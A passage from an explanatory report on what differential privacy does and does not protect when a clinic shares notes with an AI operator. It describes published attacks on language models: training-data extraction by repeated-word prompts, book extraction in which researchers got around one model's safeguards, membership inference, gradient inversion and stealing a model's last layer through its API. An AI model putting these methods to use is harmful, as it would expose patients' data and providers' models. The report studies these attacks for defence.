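*DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improves on Private Evolution by training the model that writes the artificial text. The model never sees a private document. It writes a batch of texts, and software on the owner's side scores how similar each one is to every private document. The software caps the scores so that no document counts too much, adds them up, adds noise and returns the average. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write texts with high scores. The operator could therefore run the model while the comparison stays on the clinic's machines.

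In a test without noise, training for similarity alone produced texts that were closer to the private documents but less useful as training data. Xu and colleagues therefore give no reward to a text that strays too far from its instructions.

They judged the results by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the artificial texts and measuring how often it correctly predicted the next token in real private documents. The table shows these percentages at ε = 1 per document. Each collection had 2,000 training documents except the meeting transcripts, which had 700.

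| What GPT-2 trained on | Medical abstracts | News articles | Chatbot logs | Meeting transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents, with DP-SGD | 41.6 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.1 |
| Artificial texts from the untrained generator | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 24.0 |
| Artificial texts from Private Evolution | 34.6 | 32.3 | 43.5 | 34.0 |
| Artificial texts from DP-RFT | 36.8 | 33.9 | 45.0 | 33.4 |

DP-RFT did better than Private Evolution on three of the four collections, but on news articles it barely beat the untrained generator, which used no private data. Training directly on the real documents with DP-SGD gave the best results on all four collections, but it requires giving the training program the original text. DP-RFT took about 41 A100 GPU-hours to produce 2,000 chatbot logs, compared with about 100 for Private Evolution.

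The medical result may be too optimistic for a clinic because the generator, Qwen 2.5, may have seen the abstracts in training. They were published in August 2023, a year before it came out. *SynBench* compared generators with one to eight billion weights and found that quality fell as the private texts became less like the generator's original training data. It also found signs of which records had been in the private data, even at small ε. Any ε above zero allows some signal, and the generators may also have seen some of the records before, so this does not prove that the guarantee failed.

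### Whether a model learns new facts

A model can get better at predicting the next token by learning style, without learning any facts. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests facts that the model could not already have known. One of its two collections, Geminon, has about 200,000 documents about invented creatures, and each tested fact appears in about 200 of them. The other, of similar size, contains recent news, and its test questions cover facts supported by at least 200 articles.

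The experiment used Gemma 3, an open model from Google with four billion weights. One copy was trained on the original documents, with or without DP-SGD, and then generated artificial ones. A fresh copy was trained on the artificial documents and answered the questions.

| What the second copy trained on | Geminon, correct answers | News, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 14.1% |
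| The original documents | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Artificial documents, no privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Artificial documents, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Artificial documents, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Artificial text is therefore a good way to pass on facts, but the facts mostly disappeared when the first copy was trained with DP, even at ε = 100, a very weak guarantee. The artificial text still resembled the originals overall. On a measure of this resemblance, where higher is better, the score for Geminon fell only from 0.83 without DP to 0.73 at ε = 10.

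Most of the loss came from the private learning rather than from generating the artificial documents. When Liu and colleagues skipped those documents and trained the model directly on the originals with DP-SGD, it did only slightly better. They suspect clipping, because names and numbers are hard to predict and so produce long gradients, which DP-SGD shortens the most. Private Evolution, tested at ε = 10 on a smaller model with one billion weights, taught the model none of the new facts, because the generator cannot propose a fact it has never seen. The model answered 0.2% of the Geminon questions correctly, compared with 1.0% before training.

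A model is unlikely to learn more from notes noised one by one at ε = 10 per note than from these artificial documents. Local noise followed by training is itself a central DP procedure, so at the same ε and privacy unit it cannot beat the best central method. Current central methods may not be the best possible, however, so these scores are not a strict upper limit for local noise.

DP itself does not require this loss. Under group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 10 per document weakens to ε = 2,000 for a fact that 200 documents share, which places no practical limit on learning it. On the news questions, models trained on DP text began to do better than the untrained model once about 600 articles supported an answer. The clinic's usual blood-pressure drug may appear in a larger share of its notes than those 600 articles made up of the news collection. But the clinic has only a twentieth as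 many documents, so the noise would matter more, and it is hard to say whether a model would learn which drug the clinic usually prescribes.

With current methods, an operator that receives artificial notes at ε = 10 may learn less about the clinic's habits than the guarantee allows. This is not reliable protection, because a method that made the notes more useful for training would also reveal more of those habits to the operator at the same ε.

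## What a trained model and its outputs reveal about the data

Anyone who can query the trained model, or who holds its weights, can try to learn about the notes used to train it. DP limits how well attacks on a single patient's record can work, but it does little to stop attacks that extract information many records share.

### The limit on membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to decide whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker usually has the record already, or a good guess at its contents. For example, an insurer might have a letter describing a woman's illness and want to know whether a particular clinic treated her. If the clinic's model predicts the text of the letter unusually well, the insurer may conclude that the clinic did treat her.

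Each such test returns yes or no for a record, and two rates describe its accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of training records for which the test returns yes. The false-positive rate is the share of other records for which it wrongly returns yes. Neither rate means much without the other, because a test that always returns yes finds every training record but can't tell them from other records.

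DP ties the two rates together, and the proof is short. Let D be the clinic's notes with the woman's five included, and D′ the same notes without them. Let S be the set of all models that would make the insurer's test answer yes. The test can be as clever as the insurer likes, because S only collects the models that lead to a yes. The true-positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and the false-positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting both into the definition of DP gives

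true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most 2.7% of the patients. At ε = 8, a test with a 0.01% false-positive rate could still find about 30% of them.

At higher rates this formula gives a limit above 100%, which has no effect. The definition also holds with D and D′ exchanged, and applying it to the "no" answers gives a second limit of 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − false-positive rate − δ). The table shows the lower of the two limits, with δ = 0.

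| ε | Most patients a test can find at 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% |

The low false-positive rates matter because most people are not patients. Suppose the insurer runs its test on a town of 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom attend the clinic. At ε = 1 and 1% false positives, the test flags 980 people who are not patients and at most 54 who are. A flagged person therefore has at most about a 5% chance of being a patient, up from 2% before the test. At ε = 8 and 0.01% false positives, the test could flag 596 patients and only about ten other people, so nearly everyone flagged would be a patient.

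These figures assume that ε is per patient. If the clinic had set ε = 1 per note, the guarantee for a woman with five notes would be only ε = 5, and a test with a 1% false positive rate could detect almost all such women.

### The limit on extraction

Training-data extraction is a form of reconstruction in which an attacker recovers the contents of a training record from the model. An attacker restoring a noised prompt instead starts from the altered text.

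The same argument limits extraction. Suppose one note contains a random nine-digit insurance number. A model trained without that note cannot help an attacker guess the number, so the attacker has one chance in a billion. If the model was trained on the note, that chance can rise to at most e^ε times as much, plus δ. At ε = 8 this is about three in a million, so even a weak guarantee protects a long random number if δ is also tiny.

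Facts with few possible values get much less protection. An attacker who knows the year of an admission has a 1 in 365 chance (about 0.3%) of guessing the date. With access to the trained model, that chance can rise to at most about 0.7% at ε = 1, but to nearly 100% at ε = 8. The insurance number also loses its protection if it appears in all five of a patient's notes and the clinic set ε = 8 per note. The total ε is then 40, which would allow the attacker's chance of guessing the number to grow by a factor of up to e^40, or more than 10^17.

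### Measured membership attacks

Attackers usually exploit a model's higher confidence on inputs from its training data. *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, an article by Amazon staff, describes an attack that Amazon researchers published in 2023. The attacker collects data similar to the training data, records the model's confidence on each item, and trains a small second model to predict a confidence cut-off for any record. The cut-off varies by record because some records are easy for every model. If the target model's confidence on a record exceeds that record's cut-off, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. Against an image classifier, 97% of the flagged records were training data.

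That figure leaves out how many training records the attack missed, and it depends on the mix of candidates. If half the candidates were training records, ε = 3 would cap the share of correct flags at about 95%, so it would barely have ruled out this attack. The same article reports that ε as high as 3 can still give meaningful protection in experiments. That may be true of the attacks people have tried, but the formal guarantee is much weaker.

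Language models trained on huge collections of text are harder to attack. For years, researchers could not tell whether attacks on them did badly because the attacks were weak or because the models revealed little about their training data. In 2025, Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind and colleagues addressed this with LiRA, an attack that needs much more computation. The attacker trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, then measures how well each one predicts the text and checks which group the target model resembles.

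Hayes and colleagues attacked GPT-2-style models with 10 million to one billion weights, and trained their reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. They measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. The attack did better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. Many of its decisions on individual texts were also so unstable that they were no better than a coin toss.

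DP caps an attack's AUC at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 at ε = 1. An attack on a model trained at about ε = 0.85 could therefore reach an AUC of 0.7, but Hayes and colleagues attacked models trained without DP, which have no guarantee. Even when an attack is weak on average, a few unusual texts can be easy to detect.

The result is also less reassuring for a clinic than for a company training on the web. According to the Amazon article, small models trained on concentrated, sensitive data are more vulnerable. A fine-tuning job may go through the clinic's 10,000 notes several times, whereas a web page is one of billions in the company's training data.

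### Measured extraction attacks

Researchers have extracted training data from commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating it and produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

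Attackers have since recovered much longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about 77% of the text almost word for word and Grok 3 about 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned about 96%, but only after the researchers got around its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%.

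A famous novel is an extreme case because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. A single clinical note is more like the text used in VaultGemma's memorisation tests, which detected memorised passages only in the Gemma models trained without DP. But the clinic's notes also contain standard paragraphs that staff paste into hundreds of files, and a model trained on the notes could memorise those paragraphs as it does a novel.

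### What the operator has that an outsider lacks

An outsider usually gets only text from the model, and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely words. An operator that hosts the model has its weights, so it can calculate the exact probability of any text without waiting for the model to produce it. In a 2025 study of open models, Cooper and colleagues used this method to find passages that a model would reproduce at least half the time. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel.

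An operator that runs the training also sees the gradients, which can be almost as revealing as the records that produced them. This matters most in federated learning, where several parties train a model together and send gradients to a central server instead of sharing their data. In 2019, MIT researchers showed that the server can search for the training examples whose gradient best matches the one it received. The Amazon team repeated this on images of handwritten letters and recovered a single image exactly, and three images from a batch of seven.

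The team also tested an attack by a dishonest participant who sees only the combined gradient. The attacker adds a specially designed layer to the model, in which each unit responds to one more or one fewer training example than its neighbour. Subtracting one unit's values from the next one's isolates the gradient of a single example. The attack recovered all but one of the images in the batch. When the team clipped and noised the combined gradient with DP-SGD at ε = 1.5, the attack recovered nothing meaningful, but accuracy fell from 90% to 78%.

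Small pictures of letters are much simpler than clinical notes, so these success rates may not carry over to text. Still, a clinic that computes gradients on its own machines and sends them to an operator should protect the gradients as carefully as the notes themselves. They are safe to send only if the clinic clips them and adds noise first.

If the clinic added noise to its notes before uploading them, this extra access does not increase the total ε, by the post-processing rule. An operator trying to recover the original notes then has little reason to attack the model, because the noised file is better evidence. Attacks on the model matter more when the operator only hosts a model that the clinic trained elsewhere, or when the attacker is an outsider.

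The operator's logs also hold whatever the doctors type into the model, which the ε on the training notes does not cover.

### Property inference

In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the dataset as a whole. Suppose 6,200 of the clinic's 10,000 notes mention the same blood-pressure drug, a share that a rival clinic or the drug's manufacturer might want to know. Removing one patient would lower the count by at most five, and DP makes it hard to distinguish the datasets with and without that patient. It does not have to hide the difference between a count of 6,200 and a count of 3,000.

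An attacker may be able to learn the share by using the model. They could prompt it to write 1,000 typical notes and count how many mention the drug. If the model reproduces the clinic's patterns accurately, about 620 will, and the estimate will typically be within about two percentage points of the true share.

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), Huang, Yadav and colleagues tested attacks of this sort on several models they had fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. The attacks tried to recover facts such as the proportion of patients with a certain kind of illness. One prompted the model to generate examples and counted how many involved the illness. The other fine-tuned additional models on datasets with proportions the researchers had chosen, and recorded how often certain words appeared in each model's output. From these pairs,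 the attacker learned to estimate the proportion in the target model's training data from the word frequencies in its output. Both attacks succeeded without needing to identify individual patients.

Noise added before upload does not prevent this either. Suppose the clinic applies randomised response to the drug names, again with a list of 20 drugs and ε = 3. If the true share is 62%, the operator will see the drug in about 33% of the noised notes. It can estimate the true share from that figure, as it could with the count of depression diagnoses, and its typical error will be about one percentage point. At ε = 1 the error grows to about four points, but a manufacturer would still learn most of what it wanted to know.

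The clinic could hide the share only by changing the data as a whole, for example by removing most of the notes that mention the drug or adding artificial notes until every drug appears equally often. The model would then learn the altered habits.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

An operator that hosts a fine-tuned model usually has the base model too, and the difference between them contains information about the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies this difference in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

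Researchers gave a base model and its fine-tuned version the same random text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and subtracted the base model's activations on the first few tokens from the fine-tuned model's. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data in format and subject. An AI agent that could inspect these differences identified the subject much better than agents that could only chat with the model. The result held across Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between one billion and 32 billion weights.

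The clinic's host could therefore discover that the model was trained on hospital notes even by giving it unrelated text, such as a cake recipe. DP-SGD would probably not prevent this, because all 10,000 notes push the model in the same general direction. Minder and colleagues found that a simpler defense, mixing text like the base model's training data into the fine-tuning data, removed most of the trace, although they caution that some risk may remain.

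Weights can also help an attacker find a substitute for the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, also from 2025, Morris, Yin and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights of the base model and the trained model but none of the private texts. The attacker searches a large public collection for documents that would move the base model's weights in the same direction as the original training did, then trains a new copy of the base model on them.

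In a test on a model that sorts news stories by topic, a copy trained on randomly chosen public documents was right 65% of the time, a copy trained on the selected documents 80%, and a model trained on the real data 88%. A second test, on a model trained to write web text, measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The selected documents lowered it from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 of a model trained on the real documents.

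The method does not reveal anyone's note, so it could work even if a guarantee for individual patients held perfectly. The attacker gains a good part of the skill that the model learned from the clinic's data. The method may work less well for clinical notes than for news, because the public collection must contain documents similar to the private ones, and real patient notes are rarely public.

### A fact in fifty notes

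A few dozen records may share a fact that is neither unique to one patient nor common to the whole collection. Suppose 50 patients reacted badly to tablets from a new supplier, each has one note about it, and the clinic has not yet made this public. The clinic added noise to each note at ε = 0.5, which looks strict. The operator's odds about the contents of any one of these notes can change by a factor of at most about 1.6.

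The operator may care more about whether the bad reactions happened at all. Datasets with and without the reactions differ in 50 notes, so group privacy gives a bound of ε = 50 × 0.5 = 25. That bound allows the odds to change by a factor of up to e^25, or about 72 billion, which is enough to make an improbable guess nearly certain. To limit the privacy loss for the whole fact to ε = 1, the clinic would have to add noise to every note at ε = 0.02.

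A guarantee with a non-zero δ is even weaker. Over 50 notes at ε = 0.5, the general rule multiplies δ by about 110 billion, so even a δ of one in ten billion would grow to more than 1, and the formula would give no guarantee.

The bound of 25 is the most the guarantee permits, and a real model may reveal far less, as the *ContinuousBench* tests suggest. But a clinic has no guarantee that the reactions will stay secret, and the operator can read all 50 noised notes directly.

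### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

A public dispute in September 2026 was about the difference between hiding who said something and hiding what they said. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth force acting on a fluid initially at rest can make its speed grow without limit in a finite time. The proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found it in 88 hours.

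The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. They had used several AI systems in their research and had put all their drafts into one of them, OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether the model had trained on these sessions or had access to them. They told him that the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. Buckmaster stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

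According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on 1 September after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumors concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but "cannot rule out" the possibility. It also points out that the proofs differ, as do the results on a related problem, the Euler equations, where Buckmaster and Alpöge solved a version with an outside force acting on the fluid and OpenAI's agents solved one without it.

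The next day, OpenAI gave a firmer answer. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge reached their main results in mid-August, so the denial covers their most important work. It does not cover drafts from earlier in the project, which had been under way for most of a year.

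Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, had already raised a similar complaint about another OpenAI result. On 1 August he learned that the company had proved the existence of a non-sofic group, which mathematicians had sought for years. The proof relied on a technique that Thom had developed with a colleague, Gábor Kun. Thom had discussed that technique and possible extensions at length with ChatGPT over the preceding months. He asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data, or whether the model could access them while it worked on the proof. OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke replied, "that did not happen".

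After reading OpenAI's more careful wording about Navier–Stokes, Thom called that answer materially misleading in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (2026). He could no longer tell whether it ruled out training or only direct access. He argues that de-identification may remove a name but "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea". He asked OpenAI to disclose what it means by de-identified data and which datasets and settings its denial is based on. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI had not publicly answered him.

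Thom does not claim to have proof, and he acknowledges that the model could have learned his technique from papers already published. He became suspicious because most specialists were trying other approaches. The evidence on Navier–Stokes is equally inconclusive. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appear to be different. Only OpenAI can check what its training data contained.

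None of OpenAI's statements mentions DP, and there is no reason to think it was used. De-identification is a much simpler step that removes names and similar details but doesn't limit what a model can learn from the rest. Still, the dispute shows what a customer would need to ask about a DP guarantee if a company offered one for training on conversations.

The answer depends on the privacy unit. If the unit were a single conversation with ε = 1, the bound for a proof worked out over 40 conversations would be 40, which is no protection. If the unit were a user, one ε would cover all of a mathematician's conversations. A small ε would then limit how much a model could learn from them, including the ideas, as long as nobody else had typed the same ideas into the system. But Thom had also been discussing the problem with a colleague in Dresden who used ChatGPT. The bound doubles if two users'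 data contain an idea, and it can become too weak to protect the idea if a whole research group's data do.

Differential privacy on conversations would not have stopped the rumor either. OpenAI began its effort because it had heard that the problem might be solvable, and a competitor can use that knowledge without reading any prompts.

Settings give customers some control. Mills notes that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of having OpenAI train on their conversations. Thom switched off training on 29 June, but he points out that users cannot check whether the setting works and that it does not affect earlier conversations. In *KI in der Mathematik*, a collection of comments for journalists, Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) urge researchers to think about data protection when they use these systems.

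An operator could promise in its contract with the clinic to reuse the notes only after removing every patient's name. Even if it kept that promise, its next model could still learn how the clinic chooses treatments. To prevent that, the contract would have to prohibit training on de-identified data and on anything else the operator derives from the notes.

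## Why noise on the data does not hide the model's weights

An operator that fine-tunes a model on the clinic's noised notes also has the resulting weights. The clinic may consider the model its most valuable asset, but the noise on the notes does not hide the weights from the operator, however small ε is.

Differential privacy limits how much any one note can change the probability of an output, and in training the output is the weights. The definition assumes that an observer sees the output, and it sets no limit on how easily someone can read, copy or use it. For example, Google published all of VaultGemma's weights, and the model's ε of 2.0 holds against everyone who downloads them.

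Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, give the extreme example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The program satisfies DP even at ε = 0 because the data don't affect the result, yet anyone who queries the model can easily work out its weights. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, likewise treat model privacy as a separate question from data privacy, one that arises whether or not the training procedure protects the data.

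The operator has an exact copy of the model the doctors use, which was trained on the noised notes. Training on the original notes would have produced a somewhat different model, which the operator never receives.

### What the operator holds in each kind of service

In hosted fine-tuning, the operator runs the training program, so it has the new weights, the training settings and the loss record, which shows how badly the model predicted the notes at each step. The customer may have less. Of the five cloud training services that Tramèr and colleagues compared in 2016, BigML and PredictionIO let customers download the models they had trained, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not. Likewise, when a clinic fine-tunes a closed model today, the new weights stay on the operator's machines.

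On rented machines, the clinic brings its own model. Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay (2024) report in *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* that the large cloud companies encrypt data on their disks and networks. Data in use is harder to protect because it sits in the machine's memory and processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that running a model requires full access to its inputs, outputs and weights, and that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for AI models. An operator that can read the memory can therefore copy the weights while the model runs, unless the clinic uses protected hardware.

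When a clinic uses a closed model through an API, the operator owns the weights and wants to keep them secret from customers. The clinic has no weights of its own to protect, but the operator holds its prompts and the replies.

### What input noise leaves visible

The operator also learns things that do not depend on the wording of the notes. On a rented machine, these include the model's architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers). The operator can calculate the number of weights from the size of the weight file. For example, a 16-gigabyte file holds eight billion weights at two bytes each. The operator can also tell roughly how long training took from the bill for processor time.

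Once the model is in use, the operator can count the doctors' questions and see when they arrive. If the clinic normally sends 300 questions a day and suddenly sends 900, the operator can guess that an outbreak has begun, even if the noise makes every question unreadable. The clinic could hide the pattern by sending made-up questions to keep the total constant, but it would have to pay for them.

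*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which an attacker on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. An operator that runs the model can look them up directly.

### Copying a linear model with four queries

A small model makes the point exactly. Suppose the clinic wants to predict which patients will return to hospital within a month. It takes three yes-or-no facts from each note (whether the patient has diabetes, smokes and lives alone) and adds whether the patient came back. It then applies randomised response to all four answers at ε = 0.25 each, so the total is ε = 1 per note. The operator trains a linear model on the noised answers:

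score = b + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·x₃

Each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose training gives b = 0.460, w₁ = 0.012, w₂ = −0.004 and w₃ = 0.009. The last three weights are tiny because each answer was true only 56% of the time, which hides most of the pattern in the data.

A person who has never seen the weights can recover them by asking for the raw scores of four invented patients.

| Diabetes | Smokes | Lives alone | Raw score | What it reveals |
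|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.460 | b = 0.460 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.472 | w₁ = 0.472 − 0.460 = 0.012 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.456 | w₂ = 0.456 − 0.460 = −0.004 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.469 | w₃ = 0.469 − 0.460 = 0.009 |

A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each raw score gives one equation. Any d + 1 queries are enough to copy the model, as long as no equation follows from the others. A model with three inputs therefore takes four queries to copy, regardless of whether the operator trained it on 10,000 notes or ten million.

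Post-processing does not weaken differential privacy, so the ε for each note is still 1, even against someone who knows every weight. The noise protects the patients as intended but does not make the model harder to copy.

Adding the noise during training instead would not help. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) considered such a method as a defense against copying in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*. They ruled it out because the trained model is still linear, so solving the same equations still reveals its weights.

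### Secret weights and exposed notes

The weights can also stay secret while the patient data is exposed. If the clinic sends its original notes to a closed model, the operator's weights stay secret, but the operator can read every note. If the clinic instead trains its own model on the original notes without DP and runs it on protected hardware, the operator cannot copy the weights, but the model may still repeat a passage from a patient's note to any doctor who asks the right question.

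Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the confidentiality of the user's data and that of the model as "independent of each other". A system can provide either one or both, and each needs its own design because the data and the weights take different routes through the machines.

Without DP, however, a stolen model can make the training data easier to attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or about 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer. They also copied a type of model that stores some of its training examples, and recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from the copy.

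Keeping the weights secret can therefore slow an attack on the data, but unlike DP, it does not limit how much an attacker with enough time can learn.

### Extraction by customers

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to copy it or recover some of its weights. The attacker is usually a customer, who may want to stop paying for the service, sell a rival one or find messages that will get past a spam filter. The attacker can also be an operator that only relays a model hosted elsewhere. A software company might sell the clinic an app that passes the doctors' questions to another company's model. The software company can read every question and answer but does not have the weights. A company that hosts the model itself has no need for extraction.

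Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that extracting small models could be cheap. They attacked only models in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied a handwritten-digit recognition model with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for seven cents. On BigML, they copied a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

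These services returned a precise confidence score with each answer. When Tramèr and colleagues had only the predicted category, extraction still worked but took up to 100 times as many queries.

A customer of a service that does not allow model downloads could also use the attack to train a model on a large dataset, extract it with a few queries and stop paying for predictions. Tramèr and colleagues warned that this would undermine services that recover their training costs by charging for predictions.

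### One layer of a commercial language model

The models in those tests were tiny by current standards. Earlier methods for making exact copies did not scale to large language models, which have billions of weights. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues were the first to recover exact weights from commercial language models through their APIs, but they recovered only the last layer.

A language model first turns a prompt into a list of a few thousand numbers, whose length is the model's hidden size. The last layer then turns the list into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. Since all those scores come from a much shorter list, they follow a pattern that reveals the hidden size. With enough answers, the pattern also reveals the last layer, apart from a transformation that the answers cannot determine.

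With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

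OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data.

The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 262 million of 65 billion (0.4%) in LLaMA 65B, one of the open models on which Carlini and colleagues checked their method. They saw no immediate practical use for this layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it.

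*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that the attack stops after one layer because of the limited information in an API's answers, not because researchers have overlooked a technique. This makes it less likely that someone will extend the same attack to a whole model, but it does not rule out attacks that use other information, such as timing.

### How providers respond

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. It was cheap because customers could see the probabilities of likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The attack costs about ten times as much when an API doesn't allow both.

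Restricting what an API reveals about the model can also make it harder for honest customers to protect their own data from end users. DP-ICL, for example, lost accuracy on one task partly because GPT-4 Turbo's API returned too few candidate answers.

Monitoring creates a more direct conflict between protecting the weights and protecting customers' privacy. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts, so a provider that wants to detect extraction has to examine all its users' queries together, which Carlini and colleagues call a significant privacy risk. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its 30-day retention rule. A provider may therefore protect its weights better by keeping more of its customers' text.

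### Copying what a model does

An attacker may not need the original weights, because a different model that gives the same answers can be just as useful. In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) rebuilt classifiers based on the language models GPT, BERT and XLNet, reaching similar accuracy with a number of queries equal to 5% of the original training examples. For a classifier trained on the clinic's 10,000 notes, that would be 500 queries. These language models date from 2018 and 2019, and sorting texts into categories is much easier to imitate than writing a clinical summary.

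Wang and colleagues also found that if the host adds independent noise to each answer, the attacker needs more queries but can still copy the model, because the noise averages out.

They conclude that an effective defense has to choose its noise according to the queries. They designed a defense of this kind, Order Disguise, for polynomial regression, which fits curves to data. An attacker can recover an undefended polynomial regression model exactly after a finite number of queries, but Order Disguise prevents the attacker from building a close copy.

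### Boundary differential privacy

Tramèr and colleagues suggested in 2016 that DP could apply to the model itself, so that an attacker could not use a query to tell apart two models with nearly the same weights. They left open how this would work. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version for models that answer only yes or no.

Such a model has a decision boundary, which separates the inputs it labels "yes" from those it labels "no". If the clinic's model decides whether a note describes an emergency, most notes are clearly on one side. Extraction attacks tend to use inputs close to the boundary, where a small change reverses the answer, because these reveal the most about the model. Zheng and colleagues therefore add noise only to answers for inputs within a chosen distance Δ of the boundary.

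They call the guarantee ε-boundary differential privacy. Take any two queries in this zone. Let y₁ and y₂ be the model's true answers, and let A(y₁) and A(y₂) be the noisy answers that the customer receives. The guarantee requires

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

A customer who sees both noisy answers can therefore learn little about whether the true answers match. Unlike ordinary DP, which hides the difference between two datasets, this rule hides the difference between two of the model's answers. It gives no guarantee to the patients in the training data.

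The program applies a form of randomised response. At ε = 1 it gives the true answer 84% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary randomised response, so the ε values of the two methods are not comparable. At ε = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, it gives the true answer only 53.5% of the time. If someone repeats a query, the program returns the stored answer, so averaging the answers doesn't remove the noise.

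Zheng and colleagues tried to copy four models that predicted either whether a mushroom was poisonous or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their defense reduced how often the copy agreed with the original by up to 12%. In three of the four cases, it left more than 80% of the answers unchanged. But the wrong answers are all on borderline inputs, and borderline notes are the ones a doctor is most likely to want help with.

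### How later work judged it

The defense works less well against an attacker who sends many queries. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* describes an attack that repeats queries and averages the noisy answers. On four datasets, with ε = 1, the copied models still agreed with the originals more than 80% of the time. An earlier paper on the same attack, *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020), reports nearly 90% agreement under boundary DP when the number of queries is large.

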